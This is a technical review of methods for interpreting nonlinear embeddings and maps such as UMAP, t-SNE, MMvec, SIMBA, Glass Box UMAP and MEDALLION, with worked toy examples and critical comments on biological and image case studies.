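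For a linear encoder without a constant term, encoding an ingredient alone would return exactly its column of weights, and any recipe would lie at the sum of its ingredients' positions. This need not hold for a nonlinear network. For example, a network might output 1 for recipes with both ginger and soy sauce and 0 for all others. Each ingredient alone would then lie at 0 and look irrelevant, even though together they put a dish at 1. Ginger's position on the real map is where the network puts a dish of pure ginger, which the training data is very unlikely to have contained. That position suggests which cluster ginger belongs to, but someone would have to remove ginger from real recipes to see whether they move.

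The same method was applied to 11 chemical measurements of 4,898 wines. The data had six grades of quality, but the method found three groups: grade 4 and below, grade 5, and grade 6 and above. The better wines tended to have more sulphates and less citric and volatile acid. For handwritten digits and small photographs, Hsu and colleagues plotted only the images, because single pixels were not informative enough to show.

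Hsu and colleagues also used distances on such a map to label photographs. After training on pictures and the words of their captions, they tagged each picture with the words nearest to it. A picture of ballet dancers got "girls", but also "playing", "orange" and "yellow". They point out that the colours suit the picture's tone even though no caption mentions them. Three pictures are too few to judge the tags by. The scaling is also a problem because pictures and words are both in standard coordinates, so all fifty axes count equally in the distance, although the reported strength falls from 0.317 on the first axis to 0.017 on the eighth. The formula above weights each axis by its strength, so a ranking by inner product would largely ignore the weak axes.

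### Why a trained dot product does not fix the distances

Biologists who study the gut often have two tables for the same people, one of microbes and one of metabolites, the small molecules that a chemical analysis detects. Morton, Aksenov and colleagues (2019), in *Learning accurate representations of microbe-metabolite interactions*, introduced MMvec, a network that predicts the second from the first. *VBayesMM*, a later extension, describes the model: every microbe $i$ has a short vector $u_i$, every metabolite $j$ has a vector $v_j$ of the same length, and together they give the probability of the metabolite given the microbe,

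$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j + b_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,u_i\cdot v_k + b_k}} ,$$

where $b_j$ allows for metabolites that are common everywhere. Training makes the observed amounts of the metabolites as probable as possible, while a prior distribution keeps the vectors small. The network is a close relative of the linear one that learned about canaries and oaks. Its input names one microbe, the first weight matrix holds the vectors $u_i$ and the second holds the vectors $v_j$. Only the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, is nonlinear.

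*Consumption of Fermented Foods Is Associated with Systematic Differences* draws the map by applying a singular value decomposition to the table of log probabilities. Across 249 microbes, the study found a correlation of −0.65 between a microbe's position on the first axis and how much its abundance differed between people who did and did not eat fermented foods. The sign is arbitrary because the decomposition can flip an axis. MMvec was trained only on microbes and metabolites, so the axis reflected a difference in eating habits without any data on diet.

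An MMvec biplot relates input features to output features and does not show the people sampled. In the biplot from *The microbiome diversifies N-acyl lipid pools*, which used 225 samples, the points are molecules, coloured by whether they were more abundant in people with or without HIV, and the arrows are the 30 microbes with the longest vectors. The biplot can suggest which microbes go with which molecules, but to explain a cluster of patients, an analyst has to add the patients in a further step.

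It is also a mistake to look for the molecule closest to the tip of a microbe's arrow, because that molecule may not be the most probable one. If a microbe is at 1 on a line and two metabolites are at 2 and −2, with $b_j = 0$, the scores are 2 and −2, which gives the first metabolite a probability of 98%. Moving both metabolites 10 to the right, to 12 and 8, changes the scores to 12 and 8. Their difference is still 4, so the probabilities don't change, but the improbable metabolite is now 7 away from the microbe and the probable one 11 away. The predictions alone therefore don't determine the distances. The prior favours small vectors, and centring the table before the decomposition removes the arbitrary shift, but in either case the model was trained on the inner product.

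The network may not be needed. Sequencing measures each microbe's share of the total, not its amount. If one microbe goes from 50 cells to 150 and another stays at 50, the second one's share drops from a half to a quarter, and an ordinary correlation between shares would reflect a decline that never happened. MMvec's advocates present it as a solution to this problem, but *Another look at microbe–metabolite interactions* (Quinn and Erb, 2019) argues that correlations that don't depend on the total can outperform it. Before interpreting an MMvec biplot, it is probably worth checking whether these simpler correlations find the same pairs.

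### Genes at the average of their cells

SIMBA, from Chen, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *SIMBA*, does put samples on the map. It turns a table of gene expression into a graph in which cells and genes are nodes, and a line joins a cell to each gene it expresses. The expression values fall into five levels, and the lines carry weights from 1 to 5 accordingly. Each node has a vector of 50 numbers. The score of a line $e$ is the dot product of the vectors at its two ends, and training minimises

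$$L_e = -\,w_e \log \frac{e^{\,s_e}}{\sum_{e'} e^{\,s_{e'}}} ,$$

where $w_e$ is the weight and the sum runs over false lines, made by swapping the cell for another cell or the gene for another gene. The model thus learns to tell real pairs from invented ones.

As with MMvec, nothing in that objective puts a gene near its cells, and Chen, Ryu and colleagues note that cells and genes may end up in different parts of the space. They therefore move the genes. The model gives each gene a probability $p_i$ for every cell $i$, adding up to 1 over the cells, and the gene's new position is

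$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}\, v_i}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}} ,$$

an average of the cells' positions $v_i$. This is the averaging rule of correspondence analysis, except that the weights come from a trained model and an adjustable number $T$ sharpens them. Take cells at 1 and −1 and a gene with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With $T = 1$ the gene goes to 0.6, as before. Chen, Ryu and colleagues use $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities and puts the gene at 0.88. As $T$ approaches zero, the gene lands on its most probable cell. How close a marker gene lies to its cluster is thus partly a setting of the software.

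On a standard set of human blood cells, SIMBA separated the eight cell types and placed the gene *MS4A1*, a marker of B cells, among the B cells. It placed *PPBP* among the megakaryocytes, which are rare, and *GAPDH*, which practically every cell needs to stay alive, in the middle, away from all the groups. A B cell can contain more RNA from *GAPDH* than from *MS4A1* and still lie much closer to *MS4A1*. A gene therefore lies near a cluster when it is specific to that cluster. Its overall level has little effect on its position because the probabilities of each gene add up to 1, so a gene with 800 and 200 molecules in two cells gets about the same position as one with 8 and 2.

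A gene can also lie next to a cell in which it was not detected. Single-cell measurements miss many molecules, and a B cell with no detected *MS4A1* will normally still sit among the other B cells because of its remaining genes. Chen, Ryu and colleagues give a stronger example of closeness through shared neighbours. In data on 2,034 blood-forming cells, they joined each cell to the stretches of DNA that were open in it, and each stretch to the short sequences it contained. The sequence GATAAG landed among the precursors of red blood cells and megakaryocytes, although no sequence was joined directly to a cell. This position makes biological sense because GATAAG matches the binding site of GATA1, a protein that controls the development of red blood cells. But the link between GATAAG and these cells is inferred through two steps, and a reader of the map cannot tell it apart from a direct measurement.

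A gene's position near the middle of the map is also ambiguous. Suppose three cell types lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and a gene is active in the outer two but silent in the middle one. A dot product is linear in position, so it can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. The best fit gives all the cells equal probability, which places the gene at 0, on top of the only cells that don't express it. Such cases should be rarer in 50 dimensions, because there is more room and training moves the cells to fit the genes. Colouring the cells by the gene's measured expression makes these cases easy to spot, and is worth doing for any gene near the centre and any surprising gene near a cluster. SIMBA can also add artificial genes whose lines it has shuffled among the cells, to show how specific a gene would look by chance. The published plots are UMAP pictures of the 50 dimensions, so a search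 for neighbouring genes should use the full vectors, as SIMBA's search function does.

### An arrow for each feature at each point

A different approach gives up on a single position for each feature. On a curved surface, north is a different direction in space at every point, and a feature in a nonlinear map can likewise have a different arrow at every sample. FeatureMAP, which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Dimensionality Reduction by Feature Preserving Manifold Approximation and Projection*, computes such arrows in four steps:

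1. Find the nearest neighbours of each sample, 15 in their experiments, as UMAP does.
2. Subtract the sample from its neighbours and decompose the differences. The leading directions describe the flat surface that fits the data best at that point, known as the tangent space. Each direction is a weighted sum of the input features, so the weights are available to plot.
3. Give each sample a small frame of axes on the two-dimensional map, rotated so that samples with similar tangent spaces get similar frames. The features' arrows are drawn in this frame.
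4. Place the samples by minimising UMAP's loss for keeping neighbours together, minus a term that rewards the map for being dense and sparse, in each direction, where the original data are.

A feature's importance at a sample is the length of its weight vector over the leading directions. Features have no location on the map, so readers cannot misinterpret the distance between a sample and a feature. Each arrow shows the direction in which nearby samples would shift if they had more of the feature. Arrows at distant samples have different frames of reference, so comparing them directly means little.

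These arrows don't explain the clusters, because they describe variation among close neighbours, which usually belong to the same cluster. For the canary, with the salmon as its neighbour, the second step gives flying and swimming an importance of 0.71 each, because the two animals differ only in those features. It gives moving an importance of zero because both animals move, even though moving separates the animals from the plants. A feature that defines a cluster is often constant inside it, and FeatureMAP will then rate it as unimportant.

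Yang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits fit this interpretation. The most important pixels trace the edges of the digit, which is where two people's versions of a 7 differ. In another experiment, they altered images slightly to fool a classifier. Its accuracy fell to 8%, and it misclassified 43% of the altered images as 8s. For the altered 1s misclassified as 8s, the average pattern of importance looked more like that of genuine 8s than that of genuine 1s. Yang and colleagues conclude that this explains the mistakes, but I think it shows only a resemblance.

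 FeatureMAP works from the images alone and never examines the classifier, so it can't show which pixels the classifier relied on.

The arrows also seem to lower trustworthiness, a score that drops when a map puts samples side by side that were not neighbours in the original data. On the digits, FeatureMAP scored 0.89 and UMAP 0.96, and over five datasets FeatureMAP was last or joint last of nine methods. But both methods scored 0.97 on the digits when the test was to predict an image's label from its neighbours on the map.

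SIRIUS, an interactive visualisation tool, avoids the problem of mixed distances more simply. It plots samples and features separately, treats them symmetrically and links the two plots, so the user can explore either one without having to interpret the distance between a sample and a feature.

### Maps of an existing network's activations

All these methods map the data, but none starts from the hidden layer of a network already trained for another purpose. As of October 2026, published joint maps of that kind appear to be rare. Hsu and colleagues come closest, with a method for analysing a trained classifier from its inputs and output probabilities. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and to three models of their own, using the charge, number of earlier crimes and age group of people in a dataset of 7,214 records. COMPAS spread the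 points more widely than the other models did, and they suggest this may be because it uses information that the dataset lacks. However, their map relates people to risk classes and does not include hidden layers.

Part of the difficulty is that the columns of an activation table are hidden units. If the activations are never negative, correspondence analysis of this table would produce a joint map of samples and units, but the units have no names. The averaging rule can add the input features to a map of the samples. It keeps the samples' representations fixed and places each non-negative feature at the average of their positions, weighted by the feature's values. This works for any layer and needs no access to the network's weights.

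It also measures only association, not whether the network uses a feature. In the network with two thermometers, which uses the first and ignores the second, the rule puts both at 38.04 because the two readings nearly match in each patient. The network also uses the nurse's correction, but this is zero for all six patients, so its weights add up to zero and the rule can't give it a position.

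## Which genes and pixels place a point on a map

To find out which features put a sample where it is, and not just where each feature is common, an analyst needs a function that calculates map positions from inputs. t-SNE and UMAP normally don't provide one, so two recent methods train a neural network to do this. Glass Box UMAP trains the network to produce the map itself, following UMAP's rules. MEDALLION takes a finished map from any program and trains the network to reproduce it. Both then split each map coordinate into contributions from the individual inputs.

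### A weight for every feature at every sample

A nonlinear network can have the same kind of weighted sum as a linear encoder, but with weights that change from sample to sample, if its layers have no constant terms. Suppose each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero, a function called ReLU. For any one sample, some units are active and the rest output zero. The network then reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications:

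$$y = W^3 D^2(x)\, W^2 D^1(x)\, W^1 x = J(x)\,x .$$

Each $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every active unit and 0 for every inactive one. The product $J(x)$ has a row for each map coordinate and a column for each input. This is the network's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, and standard software can calculate it. Feature $j$ contributes $J_{kj}(x)\,x_j$ to coordinate $k$, and these contributions sum exactly to the coordinate. If the layers had constant terms, part of the coordinate would not come from any feature.

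Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) traces this identity to a 2016 paper and lists later extensions to image networks and language models.

Two samples can have the same position and completely different weights. Take a one-dimensional map of two positive inputs:

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2) .$$

At (3, 1) both terms are active, so $f = x_1 - x_2 + x_2 = x_1 = 3$. The weights are 1 and 0, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. At (1, 3) the first term is zero, so $f = x_2 = 3$, and $x_2$ gets all the credit. For positive inputs, the function returns the larger of the two. The zero weight for $x_2$ at (3, 1) is right for small changes, since raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 3. But raising $x_2$ to 5 raises the output to 5, which can't be predicted from the weights at (3, 1).

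### Haemoglobin genes in bone marrow

*From black box to glass box* (2025), by the biotechnology company Arcadia Science, applies the identity to human bone marrow cells. The company took samples from two donors and kept the 12 most common cell types. It compressed the 2,000 most variable genes into 50 principal components and fed these to a network with five hidden layers. It trained the network with UMAP's loss, and the resulting map looks much like one from the standard UMAP program. The company trained the network 16 times from different random starting weights.

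The Jacobian gives a weight for each of the 50 components, and each component is itself a weighted sum of genes. Multiplying the two sets of weights therefore gives a weight for each gene. In the notation of Glass Box UMAP's *Methodology*, with $P$ for the component weights and $\mu$ for the average input,

$$y = J_{\text{pca}}\, P\,(x - \mu) .$$

A gene's contribution is its column of $J_{\text{pca}}P$ multiplied by the difference between its expression in the cell and its average expression.

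In a check on up to 200 cells, the contributions of the 50 components added up to the map coordinates to within about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The check did not cover the genes. The study's code calculates their contributions after subtracting the average over the 12 chosen types, whereas the PCA used the average over all the cells, so the gene contributions can add up to a slightly different position. Arcadia Science's later software package, Glass Box UMAP, avoids this mismatch by subtracting the same average in both places (*Source code for glass_box_umap.core*).

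Colouring each cell by the gene with the largest contribution split the normoblasts, which are maturing red blood cells, into two regions. *HBB* contributed most in one and *HBD* in the other. Both genes encode parts of haemoglobin. The *HBD* region continued into the neighbouring cluster of erythroblasts, which are at an earlier stage. Averaging over each cell type would have hidden this pattern. But colouring by the top gene draws a sharp border even where two genes contribute almost equally, and the coloured map shows only one of the 16 networks. Plotting the difference between the two contributions in all 16 would be worthwhile.

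Arcadia Science also compared the genes that contributed most to the map with the top genes from differential expression, the usual test for genes that are more active in one group of cells than in others. Many genes that ranked high in the test contributed little to the map. Arcadia Science calls differential expression only a proxy for what UMAP has learned and presents the two methods as complementary.

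Part of the disagreement may come from the pipeline. The test ranked all the genes that passed the initial filters, but the PCA used only the 2,000 most variable, so every other gene has a contribution of zero regardless of what the network learned. Even among those 2,000, a gene can differ between cell types by a small but consistent amount, which counts for more in a rank-based test than in a PCA. A low contribution is therefore not evidence against a marker gene, because a real marker may go unused.

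### Copying a finished map

Researchers often want to explain a map that they already have, perhaps one from a published paper. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, treat that map as a teacher. They train a network $\hat f_\theta$ to take each sample $x_i$ to its existing position $z_i$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat f_\theta(x_i) - z_i \rVert^2 .$$

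The copy can include constant terms, use any common design, and place new samples on the existing map. A version called MEDAL adds a second network trained to reconstruct a sample's original features from its two map coordinates.

To divide the coordinates among the inputs, Jung and colleagues mainly use integrated gradients, here along a straight line from a baseline input $x_0$, such as a blank image, to the sample. Feature $j$'s share of map coordinate $l$ is

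$$I_j^{(l)} = (x_j - x_{0j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat f_l\big(x_0 + t(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_j}\, dt ,$$

which is the feature's total change multiplied by its average sensitivity along the line. The shares add up to the difference between the sample's coordinate and the baseline's. Jung and colleagues then add the absolute shares over the two coordinates to get one score per feature.

For a ReLU network without constant terms and a baseline of zero, the two methods give the same answer. Multiplying the input by any positive number leaves the same units active, so the sensitivity is constant along the line from the origin to the input, and the integral equals $J(x)$. In practice, the methods differ in the choice of baseline and in whether the network produced the map itself or was trained to reproduce an existing one.

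Jung and colleagues first tested MEDALLION on a t-SNE map of 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. They compared it with BIR and LIMEADE, which use local surrogates. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to the map around one point, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. They also tried a method that differentiates t-SNE itself, but left it out of the comparison because their implementation took 14 hours and returned values near zero everywhere.

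No one knows the true importance of each pixel for a t-SNE map. As a substitute, Jung and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise the digits and measured which pixels these used. One was a neural network, explained with integrated gradients, and the other was a random forest, a large set of decision trees with its own importance score. The average correlations for individual images were as follows:

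| Explanation of the map | Correlation with the neural classifier | Correlation with the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with integrated gradients | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| Copy with a decoder (MEDAL) | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

The first column favours MEDALLION, because the classifier's explanation came from the same attribution method. If both use the same baseline, both assign zero to any pixel that matches it, which alone can raise the correlation. MEDALLION also leads in the comparison with the random forest, where it lacks this advantage. But neither classifier shows exactly which pixels determine the map, because a classifier needs only the pixels that tell the digits apart, while t-SNE also arranges the images within each digit, for example by slant or thickness. The results show that MEDALLION's pixels are more relevant to the digits'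 identity than those of its competitors, but not that they determine the map.

Two images of a 1 lay close to the 2s on the map, and MEDAL's decoder rebuilt them as 2s. The attribution highlighted pixels that are typical of a 2 but not of a 1. Erasing those pixels should therefore move the images back towards the 1s.

Jung and colleagues copied a t-SNE map that used 6,912 genes to place immune cells from patients with melanoma. The top ten genes for B cells included *CD79B* and *MS4A1*, both well-known markers. The top ten for natural killer cells included *NKG7* and *GNLY*, although these cells had no separate region on the map. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the map had kept information about these cells.

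Recovering known markers is a fairly easy test, though. A marker gene is by definition unusually active in its own cell type, so $x_j - x_{0j}$ is large there if the baseline is zero or typical of other cells. The gene then ranks near the top even if sensitivity to it is modest. A useful control would be to train a second copy on the same cells with their map positions shuffled. If *NKG7* still ranked high, we could learn little about the map from its rank.

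### Several exact answers for one point

Shares that add up exactly are not the only shares that do. Here are five ways to explain the sample (3, 1) under the function $f = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$:

| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian times input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
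| Integrated gradients from (1, 3) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

All five divisions are free of approximation error. The fourth compares the sample with the other one at the same position, so the higher $x_1$ adds 1 and the lower $x_2$ subtracts 1. The Shapley values give $x_2$ some credit because revealing it first raises the output from 0 to 1. Glass Box UMAP's documentation presents exactness as an advantage over Shapley-based software. This is true when that software estimates its values by sampling, but exactness doesn't determine which division answers the analyst's question.

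In Glass Box UMAP, the baseline is the average cell, because subtracting the average turns that cell into a list of zeros, which a network without constant terms places at the origin. A T cell without any haemoglobin RNA therefore has a negative value for *HBB*, so the absence of *HBB* RNA can change the cell's position on the map. The average depends on how many cells of each type the researcher collected. A sample with more red blood cells has a higher average for *HBB*, which changes the baseline for all the other cells.

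The genes that place a cluster far from the origin also may not be the ones that separate it from another cluster. Suppose gene 1 moves clusters $A$ and $B$ five units to the right, while gene 2 moves $A$ two units up and $B$ two units down. Gene 1 has the largest contribution in both clusters, but the whole gap of four units between them comes from gene 2. As with a linear encoder, subtracting each gene's average contribution vector in $B$ from its average in $A$ shows this. Arcadia Science's bar charts instead average the lengths of the contributions, so two genes with large contributions to a cell's position both rank high even if those contributions cancel.

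Correlated genes raise the same difficulty as the two thermometers, one of which the network did not use. When a PCA comes before the network, the network cannot easily use one of two correlated genes without the other, because it receives only their combination. Suppose gene 2 always differs from its average by twice as much as gene 1 does. The first component then weights the genes 1 to 2, and since their deviations are also 1 to 2, their contributions through that component are 1 to 4. The network cannot change this ratio. Arcadia Science's pipeline did not rescale the genes to equal variance, so the PCA may account for part of the rank of a strongly varying gene such as *HBB*.

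Repeating the training does not reveal this dependence, because all 16 networks received the same components. The study's error bars show the standard error over the 16 runs, which is a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. They show how precisely the average is known, but a single network can differ from that average by much more than the error bars.

The study's network also has a normalisation step after most of its layers, which divides the activations by their spread. This step breaks the simple chain of matrix multiplications, so the code treats the spread as a constant when it calculates the Jacobian. The contributions then add up, but they no longer describe how the cell would move if its inputs changed. For example, the output $x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ is 3/5 = 0.6 at (3, 4). Holding the divisor at 5 attributes all of this output to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, yet raising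 $x_2$ from 4 to 8 lowers the output to 0.35.

In the bone marrow network, the normalisation cancels any factor common to all the inputs, so doubling all 50 leaves a cell practically where it was. Multiplying the network's true Jacobian by the input would therefore give contributions that sum to about zero. The error of $3 \times 10^{-14}$ shows that the arithmetic of the frozen version is correct. To learn whether a gene moves a cell, a researcher should change the gene's value and run the whole network again.

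Jung and colleagues point out that a copied map can reproduce the coordinates without using the inputs in the same way as the original method. They add that the attributions do not establish causes and should not replace a careful analysis of differential expression. Training several copies from different starting weights would at least show which genes are interchangeable. A gene that ranks high in only one copy is a poor basis for an experiment, though even a high rank in every copy could reflect a bias that such networks share.

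### Local models and built-in weights

Local surrogates avoid training a large network, but Jung and colleagues note that their explanations can change considerably with the choice of neighbourhood and other settings. A small neighbourhood usually lies inside one cluster, so the surrogate describes what varies within that cluster, much as FeatureMAP's arrows do. A neighbourhood wide enough to reach the next cluster may be too curved for a linear model to fit.

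Rainer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Opening the black-box of Neighbor Embedding with Hotelling's T^2 statistic and Q-residuals*, object to the computing time and manual work that surrogates require. They fit one PCA to the original data and use it to explain the difference between two clusters that a user selects on a UMAP map. Their score gives every retained component equal weight, including those with little variance. In their example, one variable dominated the score even though the difference between the two clusters was too small to see when they coloured the map by that variable. A second number, the Q-residual, shows which samples the PCA represents poorly. The method is quick and its output is easy to read, but it explains the data rather than the map, because the PCA has no information about how UMAP placed the points.

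Another option is to give up some quality in the map for weights that are part of it. Couplet, Lambert and colleagues, in *Interpretable Parametric Neighbour Embedding*, change t-SNE so that each sample's position is a linear function of its features:

$$y_i = W_i^T x_i, \qquad W_i = \sum_{j=1}^{q} c_{ij} B_j .$$

All samples share the matrices $B_j$, and a small network calculates the mixing proportions $c_{ij}$ from each sample's features. An earlier version had a separate matrix for every sample, which left thousands of matrices to compare. With $q = 3$, an analyst needs to read only three matrices and can colour the map by their mixing proportions.

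On 23,822 cells from the mouse cortex, the first matrix mainly separated two broad clusters. Its top genes included *Gad1* and *Gad2*, which mark inhibitory neurons, and *Slc17a1*, which Couplet and colleagues describe as a marker of excitatory ones. The two clusters matched the inhibitory and excitatory neurons labelled in the original study.

The interpretable map preserved less fine detail than an ordinary t-SNE map, keeping on average 16% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours instead of 41%. It preserved large distances better, with a rank correlation with the full space of 0.62 instead of 0.51. Both maps kept 68% of the ten nearest neighbouring cell types. The method therefore suits questions about broad groups more than questions about rare subtypes. Its weights have the same weakness as the frozen normalisation. Changing a gene can change the proportions $c_{ij}$ as well as the feature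 value, so $W_i$ alone does not predict how far the cell would move.

### From the input through a hidden layer to the map

The maps of marrow, digits and brain cells all start from measured inputs. To explain a map of a trained network's hidden activations, an analyst has to go through two functions. The network's first layers compute $h = g(x)$, and the map computes $y = m(h)$. An attribution that stops at $h$ divides the position among hidden units, which have no names. Differentiating the two steps as one function gives

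$$J_{m \circ g}(x) = J_m(h)\, J_g(x) .$$

Glass Box UMAP does the same when it multiplies the network's Jacobian by the PCA weights to get from components back to genes.

In the earlier function, the hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$. Suppose the map adds them. At (3, 1), $h_1$ contributes 2 to the position and $h_2$ contributes 1. The contribution of $h_1$ splits into 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, while that of $h_2$ comes entirely from $x_2$, so the two contributions of $x_2$ cancel. An analyst who took the absolute values of the contributions through each hidden unit before adding them would give $x_2$ a score of 2, although its total contribution to the position is zero.

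Only the second step needs a new network. Training a MEDALLION copy directly from the inputs to the map of activations requires no access to the trained network, but the copy may use the second thermometer even if the trained network does not. If the analyst keeps the real $g$ and copies only the map, the second thermometer gets exactly zero credit, because no hidden unit depends on it. The copy may still rely arbitrarily on some hidden units over others that carry the same information, and this can shift credit between the inputs that $g$ does use.

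Integrated gradients is usually more practical than $J(x)x$. Most trained networks have constant terms, so $J(x)x$ falls short of the map position by an amount that varies from sample to sample. The shares from integrated gradients still add up to the distance between the sample and the baseline on the map. The baseline has to be an input to the first layer, such as a blank image or an average patient, and the analyst should check where it falls on the map. If it falls in the middle of a cluster, the shares describe the sample's distance from that cluster.

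### Whether the cluster exists outside the map

An attribution explains a point's position on the map even if that position is wrong. If t-SNE splits one continuous group of cells into two, some genes will account for the gap, and they will look as credible as any others. A well-known paper by Chari and Pachter (2023) criticises such maps in single-cell biology, stressing how much they distort the data. De Bodt and colleagues report that critics have compared the maps to art and to reading tea leaves, and that some want researchers to stop using them.

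Defenders such as Lause and colleagues (2024) say the maps are useful in practice. De Bodt and colleagues, who favour careful use, compare a map to a microscope because it can reveal something nobody was looking for, which other methods must then confirm. Their own maps revealed a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and other maps have revealed duplicated samples and incorrect labels. De Bodt and colleagues also argue that clustering algorithms involve subjective choices too, and can distort data even more by forcing everything into separate groups.

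That defence covers using a map to find a hypothesis, but not treating a gap on the map as established and looking up its genes. The second use is risky. For example, Couplet and colleagues reported that the ordinary t-SNE map lost 59% of the cells' ten nearest neighbours. Before attributing a gap to particular genes, an analyst should compare distances within and between the two groups in the full space.

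As another check, Jung and colleagues used MEDALLION's decoder on a t-SNE map of 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, which an earlier study had sorted into 133 types. For several kinds of neuron, the top genes agreed with known markers. The decoder did worse on cells other than neurons. Among these, it rebuilt oligodendrocytes comparatively well, and their top genes included known markers. It rebuilt astrocytes less accurately, and their top ten genes were not consistent markers. The scores for astrocytes were so low that the researchers had to combine ranks instead. They advise caution in labelling such cells from the map.

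Astrocytes are a real cell type, so the failure lies in the map or its explanation, not in the cluster. A large error means that the decoder could not recover a cell's genes from its two coordinates. The map may have lost the information, or the decoder, which minimises the average error over all cells, may have fit a small group poorly. In either case, the attribution is less trustworthy for those cells. A small error doesn't prove that a cluster is real, because a decoder can reconstruct the average of any group that the map keeps together.

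Whether a cluster exists also depends on how the analyst measures distance. In *Feature Learning for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction toward Maximal Extraction of Hidden Patterns*, Fujiwara, Kuo and colleagues (2022) placed about 300 points on two spheres, one inside the other. UMAP separated the spheres. They then added a fourth feature that split the points into three classes at random, and gave all the features equal variance. UMAP now showed neither the spheres nor the classes clearly. The spheres reappeared when the new feature's weight was reduced to 0.2, and a large weight made the classes visible. Their method, FEALM, automatically searches for weights that make points' neighbours differ as much as possible from those in the maps already found.

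They also used FEALM on 178 wines with 13 chemical measurements. An ordinary UMAP map grouped the wines by the three grape varieties. With more weight on ash, the alkalinity of ash and magnesium, UMAP again showed three clusters, but these followed mineral content and mixed the varieties. In a survey of 2,308 Americans, the ordinary map separated Democrats from Republicans, while a reweighted map also showed groups within each party that differed over spending on transport and infrastructure.

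FEALM looks for maps that differ, so it will find some, and Fujiwara and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are few samples per feature. They give 1,000 samples for 20 features as an example of suitable data, and the wine data has fewer samples per feature than that. Still, the mineral clusters match a recognisable property of the wines, and the analyst can inspect the weights that produced them.

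Arcadia Science's *Glass Box UMAP* (2026) uses the same 178 wines to demonstrate its software. On its map, proline holds one variety together and flavonoids push two varieties towards opposite ends. Ash explains only some of the structure inside one variety, whereas on FEALM's mineral map it is one of the three features that define the clusters. Both accounts can be correct because the two maps weight the features differently.

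Training determines how widely each hidden unit's activations spread, and therefore how much that unit counts in the distances between points. Many analysts rescale all columns to equal variance before running UMAP, which is reasonable for a table of wines that mixes percentages and milligrams. Rescaling activations this way removes the differences in spread that the network learned, and can produce clusters that are absent from the representations themselves.

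## Directions in a survival model's patient embeddings

An analyst can also work in the latent space without a map, by taking the direction from the average representation to the centre of a cluster and checking which features change along it. Chen (2023), in *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models*, calls these anchor directions and uses them on networks that predict how long patients will live.

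The examples use DeepSurv, a network that gives each patient $x$ a risk score $f(x)$. The patient's hazard, which is the rate of death at time $t$ among people still alive, is then

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{f(x)} ,$$

where $h_0$ is the same for everyone. Raising the score by 1 multiplies the hazard by 2.7 at every time. The last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum, $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the patient's representation just before that layer. Chen relates these representations to the patients' features in four steps:

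1. Run patients who were not in the training data through the network and record $\phi(x)$.
2. Choose a group, either a cluster or a set of examples of a concept, such as female patients. The anchor direction $\mu$ is the group's mean representation minus the mean $\bar u$ over all patients.
3. Score each patient in a fresh set by the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and the patient's own difference from the average:

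$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{(\phi(x) - \bar u)\cdot \mu}{\lVert \phi(x) - \bar u\rVert\, \lVert \mu\rVert} .$$

4. Sort these patients into bins by score, from −1 to 1. For each bin, plot how common each feature value is and the average predicted survival curve, which gives the probability of still being alive at each time.

The third step uses different patients because a chance pattern in the first set would otherwise shape the direction and then reappear as a finding. When a group is drawn from the same patients as the average, $\mu$ points in the same direction as the group's mean minus the mean of everyone else, so an anchor direction is a difference of means.

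### Five clusters of seriously ill patients

Chen's main dataset, SUPPORT, covers 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients with 14 features each. The network puts about 62% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of survival, where guessing would give 50%. Its representations formed five clusters, listed here from the shortest predicted survival to the longest:

| Cluster | Typical patients | Features most strongly associated |
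|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old, with metastatic cancer and at least one other disease | Cancer, age |
| 5 | Old, often with cancer, temperature low or normal | Age, cancer |
| 2 | Younger, with fever and high sodium | Temperature, age |
| 3 | Middling age, no cancer, temperature low or normal | Cancer, temperature |
| 4 | Young, no cancer, often no other disease | Cancer, age |

Chen ranks the features with a chi-squared test of association between each one and the score. For cluster 1, the p-value is about $10^{-225}$ for cancer and $10^{-45}$ for age, and it is below 0.001 for 13 of the 14 features. All 14 are inputs to the network, so with about 2,000 patients, almost any direction should be associated with most of them. The test is useful for ranking features but can't show that this direction is special. Repeating the test on randomly chosen directions would be a better check.

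The test also examines one feature at a time, so Chen looks for combinations by fitting a regression tree that predicts the score from all the features. One branch predicts a score of −0.63 on cluster 1's direction for patients who don't have cancer, are younger than 68 and have creatinine below 2.55. Chen warns that another split of the data may produce a different tree.

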